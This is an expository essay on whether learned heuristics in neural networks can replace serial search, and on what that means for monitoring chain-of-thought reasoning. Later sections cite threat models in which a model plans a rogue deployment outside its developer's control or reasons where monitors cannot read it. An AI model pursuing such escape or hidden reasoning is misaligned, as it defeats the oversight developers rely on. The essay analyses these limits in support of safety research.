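# Amortized search: can learned heuristics replace serial depth in neural networks?

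## Serial depth, search and the argument in outline

Amortized search means doing the work of search during training, so that a neural network can later approximate the result directly. A search program tries possibilities and follows their consequences, often over many steps that must happen in sequence. A network trained on enough solved cases may be able to produce the answer, or something close to it, without those steps. How far this works is an open question, particularly for large language models, because their design allows only a limited number of dependent steps before each piece of text they produce. Many researchers think this limit restricts how much a model can plan without writing down its reasoning. If learned judgments can replace the missing steps, the limit restricts planning less than it appears to.

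The answer matters for oversight because developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a Google DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) aim to make precise one reason for relying on that text, which is that a model has to write out any long enough chain of reasoning. This reason is weaker if a model can find good plans without a long chain.

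### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from its input to one output. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes.

Most current language models are transformers, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main components, which *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes in its background section. Self-attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. The layer then passes a new vector for every position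 to the next layer.

The layers therefore run in sequence, because the second layer needs the first one's output before it can start. Within a layer there is very little waiting, since the hardware processes all the positions of a prompt, and the thousands of numbers in each vector, at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues counted this as one of the advantages of their design. A self-attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer, the older approach that reads a text one token after another, needs a number that grows with the length of the text.

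Attention also carries information between tokens. When a model is processing its 500th token, each attention layer can read the vectors computed for the previous 499, but only those produced by the layer below. A chain of computation therefore can't pass through more layers than the model has, even if it spans many tokens, unless the model writes out a token along the way. The written token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so computation can continue from the first layer. Models that write out their reasoning get their extra steps this way.

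### Serial depth and width

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Its width is how much it computes in parallel at each step. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so the solver has to work through them in order. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

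The depth of a forward pass depends on what counts as a step. In the essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 serial steps and 100 million multiply-adds in each, so a step is roughly a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count each operation on two numbers as a step. Adding up *n* numbers then takes about log₂ *n* steps, because the machine can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. By this count, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 11,662.

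Whichever unit one picks, depth follows the number of layers much more closely than it follows width. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the safety research organization Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors, S the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. The formula gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the vectors raises this to 5,400, less than 5 percent more, although it roughly quadruples the size of the big tables of weights inside each layer. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. (What Sheffield and colleagues are after is *opaque*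 serial depth, the depth available between two points at which people can read the model's state, such as written tokens.)

In the standard design, builders fix the number of layers before training, and every token gets the same depth however hard the question is. Some newer models are looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before emitting a token, so their depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay on the episode, guesses that Astra uses three to four loops. So "limited depth" still seems a fair description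 of the leading models, though looping makes the limit easier to raise.

### Search, heuristics and amortized search

Explicit search means generating candidate actions or plans at run time, evaluating their consequences and choosing among them. Run time is when the system is used, after training. For example, a route planner searches when it lists possible routes, adds up the travel time of each and returns the fastest.

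Search uses both width and depth. An agent that has 30 options at every turn and plans six turns ahead faces 30⁶, or 729 million, possible lines of play. With enough processors it could examine all of them at once, but each line would still take six sequential steps, because the situation at each turn depends on the turns before it. Practical search programs also save work by using early results to choose where to look next, and each such choice adds sequential steps.

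A heuristic is a rule or learned judgment that maps a situation to an answer or estimate without working through the consequences. A driver who always takes the ring road after four o'clock is using one. The usual textbook example is the thermostat, which compares two temperatures and switches the heating on or off without predicting how warm the room will be in an hour.

People draw the line between the two in different places. Vendrov treats the distinction as a continuum, on which a program is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. Others, among them the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, use "search" for any general method of problem-solving, whether or not it lists candidates. *Searching for Searching for Search* attempts a definition wide enough for all such methods, but concludes that the result is too broad to help anyone find search inside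 a network. The narrow sense, in which search means evaluating candidates, is more useful for questions about depth because generating and checking candidates uses up steps. But a procedure can take many steps without searching. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations, never compares candidate solutions, but each round starts from the result of the last.

Amortized search replaces the work at run time with work done in training. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form. Write x for a situation, y for a candidate answer and f(y; x) for how bad that answer is in that situation. The best answer is

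y\*(x) ∈ argmin over y of f(y; x),

meaning whichever y makes f smallest. Explicit search solves this problem afresh every time a new x turns up. An amortized method trains a model ŷ(x) to land near y\*(x) across the whole range of situations it is likely to meet, and from then on it only has to evaluate the model. The name comes from the ordinary sense of amortizing, spreading out a cost. Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it never consults f once training is over, and *semi-amortized* if it still does, typically by making a guess and improving it over a few rounds. Most amortized models are of the full kind.

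In the essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge contrasts amortized methods with what he calls direct optimization. He points out that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem it was given, while an amortized one would find the best possible summary of the solutions in its training data. If the data contain no excellent solution to some problem, more computing will not produce one. Amortized methods also need solved cases to train on, which may come from running a search many times, from trial and error, or from records of what people did.

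### One puzzle, three methods

A map sends each of 1,000 items to another, and the problem is to find where a given item lands after 1,000 applications of the map.

The obvious method is to follow the item by looking up where it goes first, then where it goes from there, and so on. This takes 1,000 lookups, each of which depends on the result of the previous one, so the serial depth is 1,000 and more processors make no difference.

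The second method is to square the map repeatedly. If item 7 goes to item 412, and item 412 goes to item 88, then two applications take item 7 to item 88. Computing this for all 1,000 items at once gives a new map that covers two steps in a single lookup. Squaring that map gives one that covers four steps, then eight, and nine rounds of squaring reach 512. Since 1,000 = 8 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512, the item can cover the full distance in six jumps. Each jump can happen as soon as its map is ready, while the next squaring is under way, so the whole job takes ten rounds instead of 1,000 sequential lookups. The total work rises from 1,000 lookups to about 9,000, because each squaring updates all 1,000 entries.

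A method of this sort is a parallel shortcut: it reaches the result of a long sequential computation in far fewer serial steps by doing more work at once. Transformers can in principle use this one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a transformer can chain T steps of a simple machine in about log₂ T layers, with attention picking out the pairs of maps to combine and the feed-forward networks combining them. A fifty-layer network has enough layers for ten rounds but not for a thousand. Going much below ten rounds looks difficult, though. For the closely related task of following k links through the input, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves, assuming an unproven conjecture, that the number of layers must grow with log k unless the network's width grows nearly in proportion to k.

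The third method is the simplest form of amortization, and it works only if the map never changes. Someone traces all 1,000 items in advance and stores where each one ends up. Even done step by step, this takes a million lookups, but only once. Spread over a million questions, that is one lookup per question, plus one more to read the answer from the table. Answering a question requires only that last lookup, so its serial depth is one.

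Now suppose each question comes with a different map. Each of the 1,000 items can go to any of 1,000 places, so there are 1000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible maps. A table covering them all would need a row for each, which is far too many to fill or store, so only the first two methods remain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by capping the size of a computation when they measure its depth. Without a cap, every problem would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table can compute any function at shallow depth.

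### The argument

An early version of the argument was about brains. *Cached Thoughts* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with the "hundred-step rule" in neurology. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so any mental operation has to finish within 100 sequential steps, however many neurons take part. Yudkowsky observed that a programmer who had to work with such hardware would store results and look them up wherever possible, and he guessed that most human thinking consists of such lookups.

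1. What search finds can be expressed as a function from situation to answer.
2. A wide network can learn that function well enough to handle new situations.
3. Evaluating the learned function takes few serial steps.
4. So strong planning-like behavior need not involve serial search at run time.
5. A bound on depth is therefore a weak bound on capability.

Premise 1 is easy to grant, because any search that returns one answer per situation defines such a function (Amos's y\*), even if no one knows how to compute it efficiently. Premise 3 is also easy to grant on its own, since a network with a fixed number of layers takes few serial steps to evaluate by construction. Premises 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together, because a shallow network of practical size must be able to represent the function, and training must find it from a tiny sample of the situations that could come up.

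With the fixed map both hold trivially, because there are no new situations. With arbitrary maps a one-step answer is hopeless. Many cases fall between these two. Suppose every map is a shift, which moves each item some number of places down the list and wraps around at the end. A thousand shifts of c places add up to 1,000c places, which is a whole number of trips around the list, so every item ends up where it started. A network that had learned this regularity would answer at once, and correctly, for shifts that were not in its training data. Much of the disagreement is about whether real tasks are more like the shifts or the arbitrary maps, and how much accuracy they require.

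The step from 4 to 5 also needs further support, because a person could accept 4 and reject 5. Statement 4 requires only that some impressive planning works without serial search, while statement 5 requires that most of the tasks for which anyone would want to know a model's limits can be done without it.

There are three broad positions. The first is that heuristics suffice because, on most tasks of practical interest, learned judgments come close enough to what search would find that limited depth does little harm to a model's performance. The second, held by Liu and colleagues, is that limited depth restricts what networks can solve because many important problems are inherently serial. In their view, these problems have no parallel shortcut of reasonable size, so a shallow network could solve them in general only if its width grew exponentially, making it far too large to build or train.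 The third, the mixture view, is that a network uses learned heuristics to pick a few promising candidates and then runs a short search over them in parallel, within the layers it has.

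## The case that learned heuristics can replace serial search

The view that heuristics suffice rests on a claim about which kinds of programs training favors. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argued against a prediction then common in AI safety, that trained networks would contain search procedures. The reasoning behind that prediction, from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was that training tends to favor simple programs. A program that takes a goal and searches for the best action can be much shorter than a full list of what to do in every situation, so training should favor search.

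Vendrov objects that this measures a program by its length and ignores how long it takes to run. Programmers often favor short programs over fast ones too, because their time costs more than the computer's. His extreme example is bogosort, which may be the shortest sorting program but is extremely slow, because it shuffles a list until it happens to be in order.

The builders of a neural network fix the number of steps, the operations per step and the working memory before training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within those limits by repeatedly nudging them in whatever direction reduces the error. Vendrov imagines a network with 50 steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation or memory that this network uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable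 for running a better policy, meaning a better direct rule from situations to actions.

Suppose a network with this budget considers 1,000 candidate plans in parallel. Each plan gets 100,000 multiply-adds per step and 100 bytes of memory, whereas a network that considers no candidates can use all 100 million multiply-adds per step to read the situation. The limit of 50 steps is even tighter. If working out the effect of one move takes eight steps, a six-move plan takes 48, which leaves two for proposing and comparing the plans.

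Heuristics are stored in weights, which modern networks have in much greater supply than serial steps. Vendrov thinks this is also why human planning is weak evidence about networks. Evolution had to fit the instructions for building a brain into a genome, which favored compact designs, while gradient descent currently has no such bottleneck.

Critics in the discussion under the essay disputed the part about simplicity. One held that networks cope with new cases precisely because training does favor behavior with a short description, which would revive the original argument. Vendrov answered that training favors functions with a small norm, a measure of a function's size, and that this is not the same as a short description. The exchange didn't settle the matter, and he says himself that nobody really knows what sort of program gradient descent finds in realistic settings. (John Wentworth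 replied separately that search can itself run on general-purpose heuristics.)

Even if Vendrov is right about which programs training prefers, that doesn't establish how well a network can do without search. His example of a capable system is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. He calls it superhuman and thinks it very unlikely to weigh many possibilities before it acts. DeepMind claimed Grandmaster level, which is a little less than superhuman but far above ordinary players.

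### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's distinction between direct and amortized optimization, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, helps to show what such a system does instead. His formulas are for statistical inference, where the unknown is the parameter of a probability distribution, but they can also be written in the notation used above for situations x, answers y and costs f. A direct optimizer computes y\*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x) for every new x.

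An amortized optimizer starts with a dataset D of situations paired with their solutions and fits one map to all of them:

φ\* = argmin over φ of the average, over pairs (x, y\*) in D, of ℓ(y\*, ŷ(x; φ)).

Here φ is the network's weights, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the network's answer and the known solution. The first formula minimizes over answers and has to run again for each situation, while the second minimizes over weights and runs once, before anyone uses the system.

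A learned heuristic can be thousands of times faster than the search it replaces. Amos describes a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes, trained on handwritten digits. Finding good codes for 1,024 images by optimizing from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network produced codes of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos reports a speedup of 25,000 times, though these rounded figures give 20,000.

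Handwritten digits are a favorable case, though. Amos finds that full amortization tends to work best when solutions vary predictably with the situation, each solution consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers at most, and the range of situations isn't too large. A language model has to handle a far larger range.

Millidge points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing, while an amortized player has to see millions of games. But he also observes that planning has struggled where there are very many possible actions, or where chance and hidden information matter, and that amortized methods have done comparatively well there.

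### Moving the serial work into training

Training can perform far more serial computation than a single forward pass. If a 50-layer network goes through a million updates, each starting from the weights left by the previous one, the whole run is a chain of at least 50 million layer-steps. Training is not guaranteed to use this chain well, but some methods are designed to do so.

The most direct way to replace search with a learned heuristic is to have the network learn from a search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, tried this on Hex, a board game in which players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their network learned from Monte Carlo tree search, which plays simulated games from the current position, tracks how each move fares, and steers later simulations toward the moves that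 have done well. The search ran 10,000 simulations for every move it chose.

The network had 13 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter all over the board) and an output layer, and was trained to predict the search's result from the position. The researchers trained one version on only the move that the search picked, and another on the share of simulations that went to each move. Both versions failed to predict the search's move in about 47 percent of positions, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, so it would be expected to score roughly 57 percent in games against the first. This is probably because the shares show which mistakes are minor. If the search gave two moves nearly equal shares, picking the wrong one does little harm.

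After training on 400,000 positions, the better network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so one forward pass was about as good as 10,000 simulations. An earlier attempt on Atari games used 800,000 examples, but its network still played well below the level of the search it had learned from.

When Anthony and colleagues doubled the number of simulations, the search won only 56 percent of its games, which suggests that much of its work added little to its play. A shorter, better-designed search might also have matched the network, so this result does not show that 14 layers can replace 10,000 necessary steps.

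### Expert iteration

A network that only imitates a fixed search has little prospect of going far beyond it. Anthony and colleagues got past this by letting the network improve its own teacher, a method they call expert iteration:

1. The current network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. A search runs from each of these positions, with the network's judgments telling it which moves look promising.
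3. A new network learns to predict what the search found.
4. The new network takes the place of the old one, and the cycle starts again.

The second step matters most to the cycle. The search guided by the trained network won 97 percent of its games against the unguided version, so the next network had a much stronger player to learn from. In longer runs, later networks playing without search comfortably beat the full search-based players from earlier in training. The method started with no examples of expert play and no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules.

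*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration and notes that each round improves the policy by several moves of planning instead of one. The network's choices therefore come to reflect consequences that it lacks the depth to work out itself. In an ideal case where each round of search reached five moves beyond what the current network could judge, the network would account for events twenty moves away after four rounds, without any added layers. The four rounds must run in order, as must much of the work inside each search, but all of this happens during training, before the network is given a position to play.

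AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trains its networks in the same way. DeepMind developed AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, independently of the Hex work and trained it with roughly 100,000 times as much computation as Anthony and colleagues used. Researchers have since used mainly chess to test how well such networks play without search.

The Hex results also contain some evidence that search is still useful at run time. The strongest player, which beat the champion Hex program MoHex 1.0, was still a search guided by a network. On its own, a trained network played about as well as the plain search, but it played much better when the researchers added search back.

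### Learning without a searching teacher

Expert iteration needs a simulator. In Hex, a program can compute exactly what the board will look like after a move. No program can do the same for negotiating a contract or running an experiment, and there may be no collection of perfect solutions to copy either. If amortized search always needed a teacher that could already search well, it would be of little use on these problems.

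A network can learn from scores instead of solutions, so no one has to know y\*. Amos calls this objective-based learning. It chooses φ to minimize the average of f(ŷ(x; φ); x), which means that the network proposes an answer, f scores it, and training adjusts φ to improve the score. This also avoids a problem with copying solutions. Suppose half of the drivers in a dataset pass a tree on the left and half on the right. A network trained to minimize its average distance from their steering may aim for the middle and hit the tree, whereas objective-based learning would penalize that steering. However, learning can get stuck on an answer that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists.

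Scores help less when the consequences of an action arrive many moves later. Bootstrapped value learning deals with this delay. The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The method estimates the value of each state from the current estimates for the states that come next, using a rule called the Bellman update:

new V(s) = max over actions of [ r + γ · old V(s′) ]

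Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that the action leads to, and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay.

An agent can step left or right along a row of ten states, and the only reward is 1 for stepping off the right-hand end. The discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at zero. Each sweep updates every state's value at the same time, using the values from the previous sweep.

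| After sweep | State 1 | State 7 | State 8 | State 9 | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first sweep propagates the reward only to state 10. Each later sweep propagates it back one more state, so the tenth sweep reaches state 1, whose value becomes 0.9⁹ = 0.387.

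From then on, the agent doesn't need to plan. In state 4 it compares the value of state 3 (0.478) with that of state 5 (0.590) and steps right. Without these values, an agent starting in state 1 would have to look ten moves ahead to find any reward, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ten-move sequences reaches it. The ten dependent steps took place in training, so each later decision needs only a comparison between neighbors.

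Real problems have far too many states for a table, so a network estimates the values and learns from the states that the agent happens to visit. As with a table, reward can travel back through a hundred states over the course of training without the network needing a hundred layers. But an error in one estimate now feeds into the targets used to train others. Millidge calls the consequences of this "underappreciated and often unfortunate".

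Policy gradient methods avoid these borrowed estimates by making actions more likely if they occurred in games that went well. But results vary a lot from game to game, so the learning signal is noisy. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with the policy gradient method REINFORCE, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level. A teacher that searches is therefore an advantage when one is available, but a network can learn without one.

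Every one of these methods needs feedback that distinguishes better from worse. If the agent in the row of ten states never happens to leave by the right-hand end during training, every value stays at zero, so there is nothing to amortize.

### Preparation and deliberation

The idea of trading work done in advance against work done on the spot is much older than current networks. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called these two kinds of work preparation and deliberation in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. A designer can get good performance from different mixtures of the two.

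The chess machine HiTech, which grew partly out of Newell's work, shows how hardware affects the choice between preparation and deliberation. According to John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (AI Magazine, 1992), Newell noticed in the 1950s that only between 4,000 and 5,000 different legal moves can ever arise in chess, too many for the computers of 1958 to store. Twenty years later, a chance conversation about this number led to a circuit that stored all of them and tested each one against the current position in parallel. HiTech was built around this circuit, so it did not have to work out its legal moves one after another. It still used those moves in a search, so preparation had replaced only one part of the deliberation.

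Soar, a general problem solver that Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom began building in the early 1980s, works by applying rules and learns new ones from its own problem solving. When no rule determines its next step, it reaches an impasse, creates a subgoal to resolve it, and reasons or searches until it has a result. It then makes a new rule, called a chunk, that links the relevant features of the situation directly to that result. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the new rule fires at once the next time those features appear, so Soar avoids both the impasse and the reasoning needed to resolve it.

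Chunking in Soar amortizes search one case at a time. *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1984) tested Soar on the Eight Puzzle (sliding numbered tiles into order), tic-tac-toe and part of a computer configuration task. Soar improved with practice, and what it learned carried over to other situations. A follow-up, *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986), showed it acquiring macro-operators, which are sequences of moves that the program can use as single units.

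Soar can form a chunk from a single experience, while a neural network typically needs many examples to learn. Soar can also search when its rules don't determine what to do next, but a network limited to one forward pass can do so only if it has learned a search that fits into its layers.

Herbert Simon and William Chase argued in American Scientist (1973) that short-term memory tightly limits how much a chess player can work out, and that experts get around this limit by recognizing patterns they have stored over long experience. The limit is on memory rather than serial steps, but the remedy, learned pattern recognition, is the same.

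How much preparation does it take to save a given amount of deliberation? Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, work out the rate for one mathematical setting. Their method stores M solved problems. When a new problem comes in, it looks up the solution to the nearest stored one and refines it with K steps of gradient descent. For a well-behaved class of problems (smooth and strongly convex, so that each has a single bowl-shaped minimum), the memory needed to guarantee an error of at most ε grows no faster than

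(ρᴷ / ε)ᵈ

where d is how many numbers it takes to describe a problem, and ρ, which is less than 1, measures how much of the error survives each step. Their lower bound has √ε in place of ε but depends on K in the same way.

If ρ is one half, dropping ten steps multiplies the required memory by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 when one number describes each problem, and by 2³⁰, or about a billion, when three numbers do. These figures apply to a method that can only look up the nearest stored case. A network that has learned the rule behind the solutions, such as which shifts always bring an item back to its starting place, doesn't need to store the cases. The argument for heuristics depends on this kind of learning, because plain storage takes so much memory.

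### Problems with few regularities

Vendrov concedes that search may outperform learned heuristics where there are few regularities to learn, as when agents navigate randomized mazes. The right turn at the first junction may depend on a wall fifty cells away, and having seen a million other mazes is little help in guessing where that wall is. A direct policy would make no better use of the network's resources, so the network loses little or nothing by searching. Since a search procedure is also a simple program, he expects training to find one.

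This concession affects the claim about depth as well as the claim about what training prefers. A search inside a forward pass has to fit within the network's fixed number of steps. If it spreads from the entrance by one cell per step, it gets at most 50 cells away in 50 steps, so it will miss an exit at the end of a 200-cell path unless the network has also learned a parallel shortcut. In a maze like this, limited depth hurts the network even though training has given it the right kind of program.

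Defenders of heuristics can accept all this and still say that few important tasks resemble random mazes. Real cities have main roads and signposts, and most new software does things that other software has done before. Vendrov makes a similar point about people. He estimates that a person solving a problem may directly consider a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, whereas a standard search algorithm typically evaluates millions of candidates. But finding those abstractions may itself take many steps of thought.

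Millidge thinks the savings from amortization are large enough that advanced AI will probably rely mainly on it, but he doesn't expect it to take over completely. He points to research on human decisions, in which people act almost entirely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but can plan deliberately when it is new and hard. He guesses, though he is very uncertain, that advanced AI will also be a hybrid of the two.

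## The case that limited depth still binds

In a long random maze, a network can run out of steps even if it has learned the right search procedure. Researchers who think limited depth still constrains networks expect the same problem in many important tasks, including some of the most dangerous things a model could do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, any long enough chain of serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought at some point, because only a written token can carry a computation back to the first layer.

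Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. A model that merely tends to write out its reasoning could stop, for example because training penalizes long reasoning, but a model that needs the written steps would fail at the task without them. So on hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, where a monitor has a chance of catching it unless the model uses words in ways that people can't decode.

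This helps with oversight only if dangerous tasks require long chains. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model starting a rogue deployment, in which it runs inside the company that built it but outside the company's control. They accept that a model could consider many strategies in parallel, but think it might eventually have to develop one and keep revising it. That seems plausible to me, though nobody has proved it for a task of this kind. Researchers can still measure how much depth a network has and study how much depth various problems need.

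### Measuring opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations in which each operation takes its inputs from earlier ones. An operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. For a network with S weights that computes a function f, they define

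Depth(f) = min over circuits C of the longest path in C,

where C ranges over all circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in S (no larger than some fixed power of S). Because of the minimum, wasted steps don't count. If a network spends 1,000 steps on something that a circuit of reasonable size can do in ten, its depth is ten.

Measuring *opaque* serial depth requires first deciding which points in the computation people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. A function computes each readable point from the readable points before it, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest such function. A 10,000-token answer therefore has no more opaque serial depth than one forward pass at the full length of the text. If the model fed its internal vectors back into the first layer for 1,000 rounds instead of writing words, the figure would be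 1,000 times larger.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but counting the steps in the existing network gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Most of these steps come from sums, since adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

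- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers (2 steps) and applies the activation function (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which makes 3.

The total is 9 steps. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each of the two sums would take 10 steps instead of 2, so the total would be 25. Meanwhile, the number of weights between the hidden layers would grow from 16 to more than a million.

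The same counting method applies to Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The smallest version has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the nearest 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. The other four cover the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length. Reading in the tokens and producing the output adds 48 steps, for a total of 4,490.

| Gemma 3 version | Layers | Upper bound on depth at maximum text length |
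|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest version has roughly 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. In all four versions, the bound is between 170 and 190 steps per layer.

A figure like 4,490 can overstate the amount of reasoning, because 124 of the 169 steps in a typical layer of the smallest model go into adding numbers. The figure also depends on what counts as a step. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, so a multiplication can merge with the addition that follows it, and they let some calculations run in parallel. Their bound for the same model is 1,954. Such figures are better for comparing networks than for judging whether a network has enough steps for a given task.

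### What shallow circuits can compute

Complexity theorists ask how fast the depth of the best circuit for a task must grow as the problem gets larger.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if its internal numbers have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens, which is enough to store a position in the text. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1, so it can count in one step, whereas two-input operations would need log₂ n steps.

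Roughly, the result holds because each layer does many small calculations in parallel. A calculation on c · log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a table of polynomial size can hold all the answers. Threshold gates can add up the results from different positions in constant depth, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. In *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), David Chiang extended the bound to transformers with far more numerical precision than anyone could use in practice.

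If widely held conjectures are true, many familiar problems lie outside this class. One is Horn satisfiability. In its simplest form, the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from some facts and a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". The thousandth rule in a chain may apply only after the other 999 have. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve this exactly at every length, then every problem solvable in polynomial time on an ordinary computer would have constant-depth circuits, which almost no theorist believes. Merrill and Sabharwal draw the same conclusion about solving systems of linear equations.

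Being outside TC⁰ is not much of an obstacle by itself, though. Some problems outside it appear to need depth that grows only with log n. For an input of a million items, log₂ n is about 20, and a 60-layer model has enough layers for that. Logarithmic growth is also why ten rounds of squaring were enough to follow a map for 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues therefore define inherently serial problems more strictly, as those that no polynomial-width circuit can solve with depth bounded by any fixed power of log n. The standard candidates are the P-complete problems. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. A shallow circuit for any P-complete problem would yield shallow circuits for all of P.

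The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but nobody has found a general way to get the output in far fewer sequential steps. Very simple systems can be just as hard to predict. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and eight rules determine its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Predicting a cell's state many steps later is P-complete, as is the circuit value problem.

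### Planning under uncertainty

Planning also belongs on this list, at least when chance is involved. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which each action in a state yields a reward and leads to next states with known probabilities. The task is to find a policy with the highest expected reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this task is P-complete, whether the process stops after a fixed number of steps or goes on forever. They concluded that highly parallel algorithms most likely can't solve it. But they found that parallel algorithms can solve it very fast when every action has only one possible outcome.

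Repeated squaring helps explain the difference. If outcomes are certain, a table can list the best reward for getting from any state A to any state B in one step. Combining the table with itself, by trying every state as the midpoint, gives the best two-step routes. Another round gives four-step routes, and ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. In the row of ten states described earlier, four rounds would replace the ten sweeps.

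This works because the best route from A to B doesn't depend on what happens after B. When outcomes are random, no action guarantees arrival at B, so the agent has to choose between gambles. The right choice depends on the value of each place it might land, which depends on the steps that follow. The agent therefore can't plan the first half of the journey until it knows the values at the midpoint. The standard method for a fixed number of steps works backward from the end, one step at a time.

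The P-completeness result applies to a planner that receives a new set of states, probabilities and rewards each time. If these stay the same, amortized search can do the backward sweeps once, during training, and the network only has to reproduce the policy. So the theorem doesn't rule out a shallow network that plays one game superbly, but it gives reason to doubt that such a network could plan optimally in every game described to it.

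Liu and colleagues go further and prove that in certain decision processes, every policy that is even approximately optimal is inherently serial to carry out. An example would be a game in which the player sees a new diagram of logic gates with its inputs each round and earns a point for naming the correct output. The rules never change, and any amount of training is allowed. But a player that does nearly perfectly on every diagram must be able to solve the circuit value problem, and there are far too many diagrams to store the answers. A shallow network of practical size therefore can't learn the function from situation to answer, so the second premise of the argument for heuristics fails in this game.

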